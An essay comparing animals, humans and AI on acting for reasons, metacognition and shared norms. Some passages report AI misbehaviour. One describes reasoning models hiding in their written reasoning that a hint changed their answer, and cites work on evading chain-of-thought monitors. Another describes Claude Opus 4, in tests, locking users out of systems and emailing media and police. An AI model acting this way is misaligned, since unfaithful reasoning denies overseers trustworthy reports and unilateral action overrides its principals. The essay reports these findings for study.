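An agent may know that it made a change without knowing why. A reason for an action is something that counts in favour of doing it. For example, a fire in a building is a reason to leave (Niederl and Virányi, 2026, *Animal rationality through higher-order reasons*). A dog that runs out of the burning building does what it has reason to do. Philosophers disagree about whether it runs *for* that reason, because they disagree about what has to happen in the dog's mind for it to do so.

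### Responding to facts

The philosopher Hans-Johann Glock has one of the least demanding views of acting for reasons. *Practical Animal Reasoning* (Niederl, 2021) sets out his argument. An animal's activity is behaviour if perception guides it and it aims at satisfying the animal's needs. To count as action, it must also be flexible, so that the animal can respond to the same stimulus in different ways and learn from experience. Glock takes reasons to be facts that favour a response, so an animal that acts in light of the facts acts in light of reasons. He treats reflecting on reasons as a separate ability, so a dog can run for a reason even if it cannot reflect on it.

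Keil, in *Beyond Assimilationism and Differentialism*, points out that this argument depends on an "objectivist" theory, on which reasons are facts. The standard theory of action instead takes reasons to be the agent's beliefs and desires. An objectivist theory has trouble with mistakes. If a dog digs up a flower bed for a bone that another dog has already taken, no fact about a bone gives it a reason to dig, yet it behaves just as intelligently as if the bone were there. An objectivist can say that the dog only seemed to have a reason. But that requires describing how things seemed to the dog, which sounds a lot like describing a belief.

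Patrick Butlin requires a little more than Glock does. Butlin (2023), in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, argues that a program acts for reasons if it searches forward through a model of its environment. For example, a model-based learner might represent that pressing a lever usually produces food and that food is worth a lot. Given the learner's goals, both count in favour of pressing, and it presses because it represents them. A model-free learner has only a stored value for pressing, so it doesn't represent what makes pressing a good idea. It may still be an agent, since Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, counts systems trained by reinforcement learning as agents in general.

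Ashton and Franklin (2025) argue in *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* that this emphasis on planning is a mistake, because purposeful behaviour doesn't require it. They compare model-free learners to the fast, automatic side of human thought. A driver who brakes for a child hasn't compared possible futures, but still had a reason to brake. The comparison is less helpful than it looks, because the driver also knows about the child and could mention it afterwards, while the model-free learner has no such information to draw on.

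Dung objects that Butlin is describing goal-directed control, which the agency profile already covers under goal-directedness, so counting it again as intentionality would add nothing. Dung also worries that the standard is too easy to meet. When someone reaches for a cup, their brain may compare possible paths for the arm using representations that the person can neither experience nor reflect on. Few people would say that the person chose the path for a reason. Butlin accepts that philosophers often mean something more demanding by intentional action, so the disagreement is partly about words. Both agree that model-based learners have goal-directed control and that a reflective person has more than this.

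### Having beliefs

For Dung, a reason must belong to the system as a whole, in the form of something like a belief. Davidson's requirement of language would settle the matter against animals at once, so Dung adopts conditions that Albert Newen and Tobias Starzak proposed in 2022. Roughly, a system has beliefs if:

1. Its information is separate enough from its wants that it can combine the same information with different wants, and with other information.
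2. The information has some structure, typically with parts that stand for objects, properties or substances.
3. The system takes in new information, groups it by what it concerns, and corrects what it had before.

The table applies these conditions to a rat and a coding agent, using experiments on each kind of system.

| Condition | Rat | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Separate and combinable | Presses less once it dislikes the pellets, though it learned about the lever and the illness separately | Uses the same facts about a program to repair it or to speed it up, depending on the instruction |
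| Structured | Probably represents the lever and the pellets separately | Language models can represent family relations separately from the names |
| Open to correction | Learns new routes when a maze changes | Reads an error message and changes its account of the fault |

There is a fairly good case that rats act for reasons, but a devaluation test shows only that a rat can combine one piece of information with two different wants. A coding agent combines information much more widely, though it may do so less freely than it seems, since misleading names made language models worse at planning problems that were otherwise the same. Its corrections last only as long as they remain in its input or its notes.

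Dung thought it conceivable that some existing or near-future model-based learners could meet all three conditions. List (2024), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, is more confident. List defines a belief as a representation of what things are like and a desire as a representation of a state to bring about. List argues that we have good grounds to ascribe both to many AI systems, because describing only their low-level algorithms would leave out much of what they can do. For Dennett, having beliefs consists in being successfully explained in terms of beliefs and desires. List can instead treat that success as evidence that a system has beliefs, just as a driving licence is evidence that someone can drive. On List's definitions, rats, people and coding agents seem to differ in degree, in how much they can believe and how freely they can use their beliefs.

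### Taking a step back

Korsgaard (2009) argues in *The Activity of Reason* that reasons require something other animals don't have. The argument starts with simple animals, which weren't intelligent enough to work out what to do with information. To be useful to them, perception must have guided their actions directly. An animal therefore perceives food as something to eat and a predator as something to avoid. Korsgaard calls a representation that causes an action in this way the *ground* of the action.

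People have grounds for their actions too, but they also notice when a perception or desire inclines them to act, and can then ask whether to go along with it. Korsgaard calls this gap between inclination and action *reflective distance*. The person has to endorse or reject the ground, and in her view a ground becomes a reason when the person endorses it. So the fire becomes someone's reason for leaving when they endorse leaving because of it. For Glock, the fire is a reason even without that endorsement, and the dog can act on it.

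One of Korsgaard's arguments against treating reasons as facts is that it would require a lucky coincidence. People need reasons because they can question their impulses, and the world would have to happen to contain facts suited to answering those questions. This argument isn't very persuasive. It isn't luck that the world contains the food animals need, because animals evolved to live on what was there. The ability to question impulses could similarly have developed because some facts were worth taking into account.

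Korsgaard doesn't regard animals as machines. In *Reflections on the Evolution of Morality* (2010), she accepts that many of them learn much of what they know and that some make tools or have local traditions. In the 2009 paper, she allows that sophisticated animals may respond to something like concepts, and may even be aware that they and their fellows find certain things desirable. The argument about perception concerns the simple animals in which perception first evolved, so it doesn't show that no ape ever questions an impulse.

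If only humans can do this, the difference is one of kind. Korsgaard also thinks that self-consciousness turns what would have been mere causes into reasons, which is close to the transformative view of rationality. *Beyond Personhood* (Dai 2024) draws a similar line for AI. On a "mechanistic" view, an agent represents the world, has goals and acts when the two don't match, and a language model may well qualify. Dai thinks AI systems don't qualify on a "volitional" view, which requires an agent to actively make decisions according to its own desires.

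To test for reflection, we need to know what difference it makes to behaviour. *Two kinds of purposive action* contrasts actions that occur because they are in fact reasonable with actions that occur because the agent takes them to be reasonable. Niederl and Virányi make the more demanding condition precise by saying that an agent responds reflectively to a reason if it recognises that a fact favours an action, and acts or tries to act because of this. The agent doesn't need a word or an explicit concept for "favours", since hardly any adult uses one when making an ordinary decision.

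### Chimpanzees and discredited evidence

Giacomo Melis and Susana Monsó proposed a way to look for this kind of reflection in animals. Suppose Amy says it is raining. If you look out of the window and see that it isn't, you have an *overriding defeater*, which is evidence for the opposite belief. If you learn instead that Amy is unreliable, you have an *undermining defeater*, which shows that her statement is poor evidence but not whether it is raining. Melis and Monsó argue that responding to an undermining defeater requires a thought about the evidence itself.

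Schleihauf, Sanford and colleagues (2025) tested this at a sanctuary in Uganda in *Chimpanzees rationally revise their beliefs*. A chimpanzee got a clue about which box held food and chose one, then got another clue and could change its choice. Seeing the food was stronger evidence than hearing it rattle. Traces of food were weaker still, according to *Chimps Can Revise Beliefs When Confronted With Conflicting Evidence. Can You?* (Luntz, 2025). There were five experiments, with groups of 15 to 23 animals, according to 404 Media's *Chimps Are Capable of Human-Like Rational Thought, Breakthrough Study Finds*.

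| Experiment | What the experimenters did | What the chimpanzees did |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Gave the stronger clue first or second | Changed boxes more often when the stronger clue came second |
| 3 | Took away the box with the strong clue, leaving a box with a weak clue and an empty one | Mostly chose the box with the weak clue |
| 4 | Repeated an old clue or gave a new one, such as dropping in a second piece of food | Changed boxes more often after a new clue |
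| 5 | Discredited the first clue or left it intact | Changed boxes more often when the clue was discredited |

Nautilus' *Chimps Can Change Their Minds. Why Can’t We?* (2025) reports that the chimpanzees made rational choices two or three times as often as irrational ones. The abstract of a later talk, *Rational Belief Revision in Chimpanzees* (2026), gives sample sizes of 15 for the first two experiments and 22 for what appears to be the fifth. In each of these experiments, the chimpanzees' behavior differed significantly between conditions (p < 0.001).

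We can compare their choices with what probability theory recommends. Let $L_1$ be how many times likelier the first clue is if the food is on the left than if it is on the right, and let $L_2$ be the corresponding number for a second clue that points right. If both boxes were equally likely at the start and the clues are independent,

$$\frac{P(\text{left})}{P(\text{right})} = \frac{L_1}{L_2}.$$

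Suppose seeing food has a strength of 20 and hearing it has a strength of 3. A chimpanzee that sees food on the left and then hears a rattle on the right should stay with the left, because the odds still favour it by 20 to 3. If the chimpanzee first hears a rattle on the left and then sees food on the right, it should switch.

This pattern alone doesn't require thoughts about evidence. A program that multiplied such numbers would pass the first two experiments without representing any clue as a reason. Experiment 3 shows that the chimpanzees hadn't forgotten the weak clue, and experiment 4 shows that they weren't just counting clues, but a program could pass these two as well with a slightly longer calculation.

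Experiment 5 is therefore the important one. In one version, a chimpanzee chose a box because it saw what looked like food through blurry glass. The experimenter revealed a screen with a picture of an apple stuck to it, or a clear screen that left the evidence intact. In the other version, the chimpanzee chose a box that rattled, and the experimenter took out a stone, which would explain the rattle, or a leaf, which wouldn't. The chimpanzees switched boxes more often after the picture or the stone, and the effect didn't differ noticeably between the two versions.

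Schleihauf and colleagues conclude that chimpanzees "metacognitively evaluate conflicting pieces of evidence". Schleihauf told ScienceAlert that reflective responsiveness means being aware of why one holds a belief, and that changing one's mind when that reason is defeated is evidence of such awareness. In Scientific American's *Chimps Can Weigh Evidence and Update Their Beliefs Like Humans Do*, the psychologist Christopher Krupenye, who wasn't involved, agrees that chimpanzees have a complex awareness but leaves open what their thoughts are like; they might think mainly in pictures.

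Niederl and Virányi are more sceptical, arguing in a footnote that the new information overrode the earlier evidence instead of undermining it. If the chimpanzees expected each box to contain only one thing, finding a stone was direct evidence that the box held no food. They could then have switched boxes without considering whether the rattle had been good evidence of food.

A third box, about which the chimpanzee has no clue, could help to decide this. After seeing the stone come out of the first box, the chimpanzee should be as likely to choose that box as the third if the stone only undermined the rattle. It should prefer the third if it took the stone as evidence that the first box held no food. Before the test, it would have to learn that a box can hold both a stone and food.

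Other experiments have a different weakness. In a 2015 study, a person pointed dogs to the right container, then sometimes to an empty one, then reliably to the right one again. The dogs tended to stop following that person's pointing but still followed a newcomer's. They may have judged the first person unreliable, or they may simply have stopped associating that person's pointing with food. Niederl and Virányi call this ambiguity the *Acquisition Problem*. When an animal learns that a source is unreliable by being repeatedly misled, it also learns a simple rule that would produce the same behaviour.

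*Nonverbal Rationality?* used a different type of clue to try to avoid this. Two-year-old children, dogs and pigs watched one person whose actions reliably showed where a reward was and another whose actions were right only half the time. Both people then used a new action. *Adults show selective responses to unreliability based on the strength of counterevidence* reports that none of the groups trusted the reliable person more than the unreliable one, although adults do respond selectively. Young children may therefore lack this ability too, or the task may have been too hard for them.

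Niederl and Virányi suggest another test. An animal learns separately that two tunnels lead to food, that one tunnel is opaque, and that a person competes with it for food. The opacity becomes a reason to choose that tunnel only when the competitor is watching. If the animal chose the opaque tunnel at its first opportunity, it would be responding to a change in what the opacity counted in favour of, since it couldn't have learned beforehand to choose that tunnel when watched.

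The chimpanzee study is still the best evidence that a nonhuman animal can take into account how strong its evidence is. But it concerns reasons for *believing* that food is in a box. Korsgaard's reflective person can also ask whether to act on a desire, and the experiments didn't require the chimpanzees to decide whether wanting the food was a good reason to take it.

### Declining a hard question

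Reflecting on a belief seems to require some access to one's own mind. Opt-out tests look for a simple form of this. The subject can take a test and win a large reward for a correct answer, or decline and get a smaller one for certain. If $R$ is the large reward, $r$ the small one and $p$ the chance of answering correctly, the subject should decline whenever

$$pR < r.$$

An animal that gets six pellets for a correct answer, none for a wrong one and four for declining to answer should decline when its chance of being right is below two in three. To do this well, it needs some indication of how likely it is to be right.

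In 2007, Allison Foote and Jonathon Crystal had rats classify bursts of noise as short or long, and sometimes let them decline the test. The rats declined most often when the length was close to the boundary between short and long. They also did worst on those lengths when they had to answer.

An associative learner could do the same. Suppose its answers about noises near the boundary have been right 55% of the time. Answering such a noise has a stored value of about 3.3 pellets, while declining has a value of 4, so the learner declines. It has learned that answering middling noises earns fewer pellets than declining, without learning that it is uncertain. It can even do better on tests it chooses to take than on tests it is forced to take. Its hearing varies a little from trial to trial, and it tends to decline when a noise happens to *sound* middling, which is when it would most often be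 wrong.

Robert Hampton's *Rhesus monkeys know when they remember* (2001) used a memory task instead. Two monkeys saw a picture, waited, and then chose whether to take a test on it. They made this choice before seeing the possible answers, and nothing on the screen showed how hard the test would be. The monkeys were more accurate when they had chosen the test than when they had no choice. They declined the test more often when Hampton left out the picture, leaving them nothing to remember.

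The associative explanation can be extended to cover this if a weak memory acts as a cue that the monkey has learned to treat like a middling noise. But that cue is a state of the monkey's own memory, so a monkey that uses it to decide whether to take a test is monitoring its own cognitive state. This is metacognition in a modest sense, even if the monkey never thinks "I have forgotten".

Chimpanzees also seem to take their own uncertainty into account after making a choice. Jones and Call (2024), in *Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) recognize that their guesses could be wrong*, let chimpanzees pick one of two cups, then offered to swap it for a smaller but certain reward. The chimpanzees accepted more often when they hadn't seen where the food was hidden. In a second experiment, they never saw the food being hidden but still accepted more often when there were more hiding places, so they weren't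 just reacting to whether they had seen the food.

Opt-out tests suit language models because the models' self-reports are weak evidence. Christopher Ackerman's *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (2025) used two games instead of self-reports. In one, a model could answer a question itself or pass it to a teammate. In the other, it saw a question again, with its first answer hidden, and was told to give a different answer. To do that reliably, it had to anticipate what it would have said.

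Models released since early 2024 showed increasingly strong signs of both abilities. The probabilities they assigned to possible answers also suggested an internal signal of confidence that could guide their choices. But the abilities were limited and depended on context, and Ackerman thought they differed in quality from human ones. Models of similar general ability also differed in these abilities, perhaps because their developers trained them differently after the initial training on text.

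The counterpart to the associative explanation here is that a model may pass on a question because it *looks* hard, for example because its subject is obscure. To rule that out, a researcher can check whether a model's choices predict its own mistakes better than they predict another model's mistakes on the same questions, since a question that merely looks hard should look hard to both.

A subject can pass any of these tests without meeting Korsgaard's standard. It can be unsure of an answer without knowing what its belief is based on, much as people sometimes feel they have forgotten something but can't say what.

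### The reasons people and models give

People can usually say why they did something. In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (2005), Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues tested whether this shows that they know their reasons. They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. The experimenter then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for an explanation, but on three of the 15 pairs used sleight of hand to hand over the other photograph instead.

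People noticed at most about a quarter of the swaps. The rest of the time they explained a choice they hadn't made, sometimes mentioning features that only the wrong face had, such as earrings. This effect is called *choice blindness*. Claude models did something similar when they claimed to have meant a word that an experimenter had put in their answer. People also explained swapped and genuine choices in much the same way, which suggests that they make up some of their ordinary explanations afterwards too.

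The experiment shows that a fluent explanation is weak evidence about what caused a choice. But choosing between two strangers' faces is a small decision, and people may have no clear reason for it, so the experiment doesn't show that someone who has spent a month deciding whether to change jobs is equally mistaken about their reasons.

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. If the reasoning leads to the answer, reading it should show why the model answered as it did. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic checked this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, for instance a remark that a professor favoured a particular answer. When the hint made a model change to the suggested answer, they looked for any mention of the hint in its written reasoning. The basic measure was

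$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{\text{changed answers whose reasoning mentions the hint}}{\text{all answers that the hint changed}}.$$

Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 about 39%. In the other cases, the models gave arguments for the answer without mentioning that the hint had changed it.

The result depends on how much a model needs its written reasoning. Scott Emmons and colleagues, in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025), made the hints harder, so that a model had to work through several steps to use them. The models then revealed in their reasoning that they were using the hint. A model can apparently act on a professor's opinion without mentioning it, but it can't as easily do a long calculation without writing it out. The percentages are for models from 2025 and may be quite different for current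 ones.

The percentages for models aren't directly comparable with the human figure. Johansson and Hall counted how often people noticed that a choice wasn't theirs, while Chen and colleagues counted how often a model mentioned an influence on a choice it had made. A fairer comparison would give people the same questions and hints, have them write down their reasoning, and count how often they mention the hint.

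### Does human failure narrow the gap?

Choice blindness weakens one argument for a difference in kind, that people report their real reasons while language models invent plausible ones, because people invent reasons too. It is also a problem for Korsgaard if she holds that people endorse their reasons for most of their actions. Someone who is wrong about why they acted has endorsed a mistaken explanation rather than the reason they acted on.

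But Korsgaard needs to claim only that people can question their grounds and sometimes act differently as a result. Neither choice blindness nor unfaithful reasoning counts against that, because people can have a capacity that often fails. For the same reason, we can't conclude from language models' unfaithful explanations that they lack this capacity, though human failure doesn't show that they have it either.

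A more informative test would be whether learning about an influence changes what the agent does. A manager who discovers that they have been favouring tall applicants can decide that height is a bad reason and try to ignore it, though they may not entirely succeed. An experimenter could show a coding agent records of its own choices that reveal a similar bias, without saying whether the bias is good or bad. If the agent judged the influence to be a poor reason, and the influence shrank in later choices where nobody mentioned it, the agent would be doing something close to what Korsgaard describes. The experimenter should also include influences that are worth keeping, because an agent that dropped every influence it learned about would be following a rule rather than assessing its reasons.

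## Shared goals and social norms

People get some of their reasons for acting from other people. Someone who has agreed to help a friend move a piano has a reason to turn up that a neighbour who is free but hasn't agreed doesn't have, and the friend can complain if they stay at home. Tomasello thinks this kind of shared agency was the last to evolve in the line that led to humans. But chimpanzees also work together, and groups of language models can settle on common rules. To compare these cases, we need to know what sharing a goal involves beyond two agents doing useful things at the same time.

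### What a joint goal adds

Two strangers may walk side by side because both are heading for the station. If they were walking there *together*, neither could turn off down a side street without a word. Tomasello, Carpenter and colleagues (2005), in *Understanding and sharing intentions*, draw on the philosophers Michael Bratman and Margaret Gilbert to explain the difference. On their account, a joint goal adds three things to two individual goals:

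- *Mutual knowledge.* Each person wants the two of them to do it together, and both know this.
- *Complementary roles.* One person holds a box steady while the other cuts it open. Each understands both jobs, so they can swap or help each other.
- *Commitment.* Each wants the other to stick to the goal, and is likely to object if the other gives up.

These additions are hard to see while everything goes well. A child who takes turns with an adult to add blocks to a tower may have a joint goal, or she may be building her own tower and waiting for the adult's hand to get out of the way. One test is to finish the tower while she is out of the room. She should be pleased if she only wanted a tower, and disappointed if she wanted to build it with the adult. Another test is for the adult to stop helping.

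### When the partner stops

Warneken, Chen and Tomasello (2006), in *Cooperative Activities in Young Children and Chimpanzees*, tested 32 children, half of them 18 months old and half 24 months, on four tasks that each needed two people. In one, the child could reach a toy only while the adult held up the cylinder that contained it. In another, the child and the adult had to pull a long tube open from both ends. The other two were games without a prize, such as bouncing a block on a trampoline that collapsed unless someone held each side. On some trials the adult stopped for 15 seconds, looked at the child and ignored whatever the child did.

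Three human-raised chimpanzees, aged 33 to 51 months, did similar tasks with a familiar caretaker, for food instead of toys. The table shows what the children and chimpanzees mainly did during the interruptions, as average percentages.

| Main behaviour | Children, 18 months | Children, 24 months | Chimpanzees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left or played with something else | 23% | 17% | 33% |
| Tried to do the task alone | 29% | 22% | 54% |
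| Waited, ready to continue | 26% | 22% | 13% |
| Tried to bring the partner back | 22% | 38% | 0% |

Every child signalled to the adult at least once, for instance by pushing the tube towards him or saying "Lift it". The children signalled in about 60% of interruptions, though often only briefly. The chimpanzees did not signal in any of 22 interruptions. Yet two of them had reliably opened the tube with the caretaker when there was food inside, and in other experiments all three had asked people for help with containers they couldn't open.

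Twenty-two interruptions of three animals are still evidence about only three animals. Suppose half of all young chimpanzees would never signal in such a test. The chance that three chosen at random would all be of that sort is

$$0.5^3 = 12.5\%,$$

so the result is compatible with signalling being quite common in the species. The children's result is much firmer. If even 10% of children never signalled, the chance that all 32 would do so is only about 3%. The researchers also couldn't score the chimpanzees' glances reliably, so they may have missed appeals made by looking. In an earlier experiment that Warneken and colleagues describe, one male chimpanzee sometimes took his partner by the arm and led her to the apparatus. They don't count this as communication, but he seems to have understood that he needed her.

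The children's signals could also mean that they saw the adult as a kind of tool and were trying to get it working again. Warneken and colleagues can't rule this out, but they point out that 30 of the 32 children tried at least once to put a toy back after getting it out, apparently so that the activity could continue. That shows that the children enjoyed more than owning the toy, though they may have enjoyed the machine and not the company. The way children leave an activity is better evidence that they see a partner as more than a tool, because people don't take leave of tools. *Bonobos engage in joint commitment* (Heesen, Bangerter and colleagues, 2020) cites experiments in which children said something to their partner on breaking off if they had been playing together, but not if they had been playing side by side.

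### Apes with other apes

A chimpanzee may see little point in a trampoline game with a human, so Heesen and colleagues interrupted something bonobos already do together: grooming. They studied 15 bonobos at a French zoo, according to Science News' *Bonobos, much like humans, show commitment to completing a joint task*. A keeper either called one partner away for food or worked a door so that the whole group expected a meal. Pairs resumed grooming 80% of the time after the first kind of interruption and 83% after the second, compared with 50% and 66% for bonobos that had been grooming themselves or playing alone.

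The researchers take this difference as a sign of commitment to the partner. But a pair contains two animals that can start again, while a lone bonobo has only itself. Suppose each partner is as likely to restart as a lone bonobo, and the other always goes along with it. Pairs should then resume with a probability of

$$1-(1-0.50)^2 = 0.75 \quad\text{or}\quad 1-(1-0.66)^2 \approx 0.88.$$

These figures are close to the observed 80% and 83%, so the difference need not reflect commitment. The bonobos usually returned to the same spot and hardly ever turned to another partner first, but the old partner may have been the nearest.

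When the bonobos resumed an interrupted activity, the one that had broken off was somewhat more likely to signal than the one left waiting, a little like a person apologizing for stepping away. But contrary to prediction, a bonobo called away alone was less likely to signal before leaving, even though it was the only one letting its partner down.

Heesen, Zuberbühler and colleagues (2021), in *Evidence of joint commitment in great apes' natural joint actions*, studied natural interruptions instead of staged ones. They watched 25 bonobos and 25 chimpanzees for about 1,300 hours and recorded what happened when a noise or another ape disturbed their grooming or play. Both species often resumed with the same partner in the same place, and went back to the same body part or type of play. The researchers had expected friendship and rank to influence this, as they influence human politeness, but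 neither did. *Assessing joint commitment as a process in great apes* (Heesen, Bangerter and colleagues, 2021) examined 1,242 bouts of play and grooming for the equivalent of greetings and goodbyes. Bonobos' signals at the start and end of an activity varied with how socially close the partners were, as politeness does in people, but chimpanzees' signals didn't.

In *Rethinking Human Development and the Shared Intentionality Hypothesis*, Moll, Nichols and Mackey (2020) accept that shared intentionality sets humans apart, but see two problems with how psychologists have argued for such claims. The first, which critics call "raising the bar", is that when apes turn out to have an ability, researchers look for human uniqueness in a more advanced one. The second is that experiments have often compared human infants with older apes, so differences in the results could be due to age rather than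 species. The chimpanzees in the 2006 experiment were about twice as old as the children, and nobody knows which ages would make a fair match.

Apes clearly coordinate, and they often go back to a partner they have left. In some experiments, they tried to restart a game with a passive human. The evidence that an ape thinks its partner *ought* to continue is much weaker, because an ape that only wanted more grooming would do most of the same things.

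### Objecting to a broken rule

Even when people have no stake in an activity, they hold others to its standards. Rakoczy, Warneken and Tomasello (2008), in *The Sources of Normativity*, tested when this begins. They taught 24 two-year-olds and 24 three-year-olds simple invented games. In one, called "daxing", the player pushed a block across a board with a bat until it fell into a gutter. The experimenter also tipped the board so that the block slid in, and treated this as a mistake. Then a puppet called Max said he was going to dax, and tipped the board. In a control condition, the experimenter presented both ways of moving the block as equally good, and Max didn't say he was daxing.

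Three-year-olds objected in terms of how the game *should* go, for example "No! It does not go like this!" They did so more often when Max had made a mistake. Two-year-olds also objected more when he had made a mistake, but mostly by giving orders such as "Take the stick!"

A second experiment, with 24 other three-year-olds, was stricter. In both conditions, the children learned a game and Max then built with the blocks. The only difference was whether he had said he would join the game or would rather build. The children protested far more when he had said he would join, so they weren't objecting to building as such. Another 24 two-year-olds showed the same pattern with easier games, though again without words like "should". Rakoczy and Schmidt describe the children's conclusions as "agent-neutral", meaning that the rule applies to anyone who plays.

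Brandl, Esken and colleagues (2015), in *Young children's protest*, point out that such protests have more than one possible explanation. A child who hears Max say he will dax, and then sees him do something else, may just be helping him do what he said, rather than enforcing a rule. To separate the two explanations, a variant could have Max say, "I'm daxing, and I want to do it my own way". A child who cared about the rule would still correct him, but one who only wanted to help would have no reason to.

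*Developing an understanding of social norms and games* argues that the rules that define a game aren't social norms, so the experiments reveal only a limited amount about how children come to understand norms. Someone who moves a rook diagonally is no longer playing chess, but someone who pushes into a queue is still in the queue and has wronged the people behind. The criticism is fair, but the children did distinguish a mistake from an identical action that wasn't a mistake. They may not have thought of the rule as belonging to their group. Moll and colleagues suggest that a girl whose mother shows her how to prepare a potato takes this to be the right way to do it, without realising that other cultures might do it differently.

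Chimpanzees have shown less sign of enforcing rules on others' behalf. In *No Third-Party Punishment in Chimpanzees* (2012), Katrin Riedl and colleagues found that chimpanzees punished thieves that took their own food, which requires only anger at the loss, but not thieves that took another chimpanzee's food.

### Conventions among language models

Language models can develop shared conventions without anyone choosing them. Ariel Flint Ashery, Luca Maria Aiello and Andrea Baronchelli showed this in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2025). They ran groups of 24 to 200 copies of a model. In each round, the software paired two copies at random, and each chose a name from the same list. Both copies gained points if the names matched and lost points if they didn't. Each copy had a record of only its own recent rounds, and nobody told it that it belonged to a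 larger group. Each group still settled on a single name.

The process reinforces itself. With ten names to choose from, two copies choosing at random match one time in ten. But suppose four of a copy's last five partners chose the same name. If that sample is typical, choosing that name should produce a match 80% of the time. The copy switches to it, so the copy's later partners see that name more often.

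Groups favoured certain names even when a single copy showed no preference beforehand, so testing members individually isn't enough to predict a group's convention. A large enough minority that kept using a different name could convert the rest.

This is real coordination, but it doesn't require any of the three things a joint goal adds. Each copy could be pursuing its own points. Much simpler programs that only track which names have worked can also reach agreement in such games. A copy also doesn't have to think that a mismatched partner has done anything wrong. A convention like this becomes a norm only when members of the group treat a departure from it as a mistake, not just a lost point.

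One could adapt the 2006 experiment to AI by having two agents work on a program that needs both of them, then making one stop replying. The other might message it, try to do both jobs or give up. An agent might send messages even if it saw the other only as a tool, so the experimenter should then offer one agent a more valuable task. An agent with only its own goal should leave whenever that serves the goal better, while one that treats the work as a commitment should at least tell its partner first, and perhaps ask to be released. The instructions mustn't mention cooperation or good manners, or the agent may only be doing as it was told.

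Commitments also have to belong to something that lasts. A chatbot that promises to check a result tomorrow may have no record of this the next day, so a person can't hold it to the promise in the usual way, though they can complain to the company. An agent with stored notes can at least find out what it promised.

### Four ways to follow a norm

Four things could explain why a driver stops at a red light. The car in front may have stopped, leaving no choice. Years of lessons and fines may have made braking automatic. The driver may understand that a red light *requires* drivers to stop, even on a road where most of them don't. Or the driver may blame people who go through red lights, and feel at fault after doing it. Seeing the driver stop is therefore poor evidence of which explanation is right.

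| | Humans | Other animals | AI systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaving as a norm requires | Yes | Yes, like a dog that stays off the sofa | Yes |
| Having been trained to | Yes, in part | Yes, in pets and many captive animals | Yes, by developers |
| Representing the norm | Yes, probably by the age of three | Hard to tell from an expectation about what usually happens | Models can state rules and apply them, but how far this guides their actions varies |
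| Holding oneself and others to it | Yes | Apes retaliate for their own losses; bonobos' signals are suggestive | Models criticise breaches, but it is unclear whether they hold themselves to the same rule |

One can test whether a system represents a norm by separating what usually happens from what ought to happen. Suppose nine out of ten players cheat in an invented game. A system that represented the rule would expect the next player to cheat and still call it a mistake, while one that had learned only the pattern would expect the cheating without judging it wrong. Current language models would probably pass, because people often write complaints about common behavior. The game shouldn't be called daxing, the name used in an experiment with children, since a model may well have read about that experiment. A model could also pass by describing the rule correctly while breaking it in its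 own moves. The experimenter should therefore also let it play, and check whether changing its internal representation of the rule changes both its judgments of others and its own moves.

Some models have acted on their judgments of wrongdoing as well as stating them. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 reports tests in which the model found evidence of serious wrongdoing by its users. When it had suitable tools and its instructions told it to take initiative and act boldly, it often acted against them, for instance by locking them out of systems or emailing the media and the police. This resembles holding others to a norm, but it may also be explained by those instructions and by the many stories about whistleblowers the model was trained on. It is harder to show that an agent holds itself to a norm. The best evidence would be that it gave up a reward to keep a rule when it had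 no reason to think anyone was checking, and that it reported its own breaches.

As with goals, the fact that models' norms came from people does not by itself show that models merely reflect human norms. Models learned from human text what people approve of, and developers then rewarded them for complying, but people also get most of their norms from others. Models also do more than repeat norms they have read. Their training may have taught them how to coordinate, and may explain why groups favour some names, but no text specified which name Ashery's groups should agree on.

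The argument is stronger if it is about what keeps a norm in force now. People maintain their norms by criticising one another, answering the criticism and sometimes changing the rule. A three-year-old who corrects Max is already taking part in this. A model's main norms stay in force because a company trains them in, and the company can replace them without persuading the model of anything. In that sense most of its norm-following depends on ours, however well it represents the rules. This could change for agents that work together over long periods. If established agents corrected newcomers even when this left them worse off, and continued after they stopped earning points for matching, they would be maintaining the norm themselves, even if they had first learned from human text that groups behave this way.
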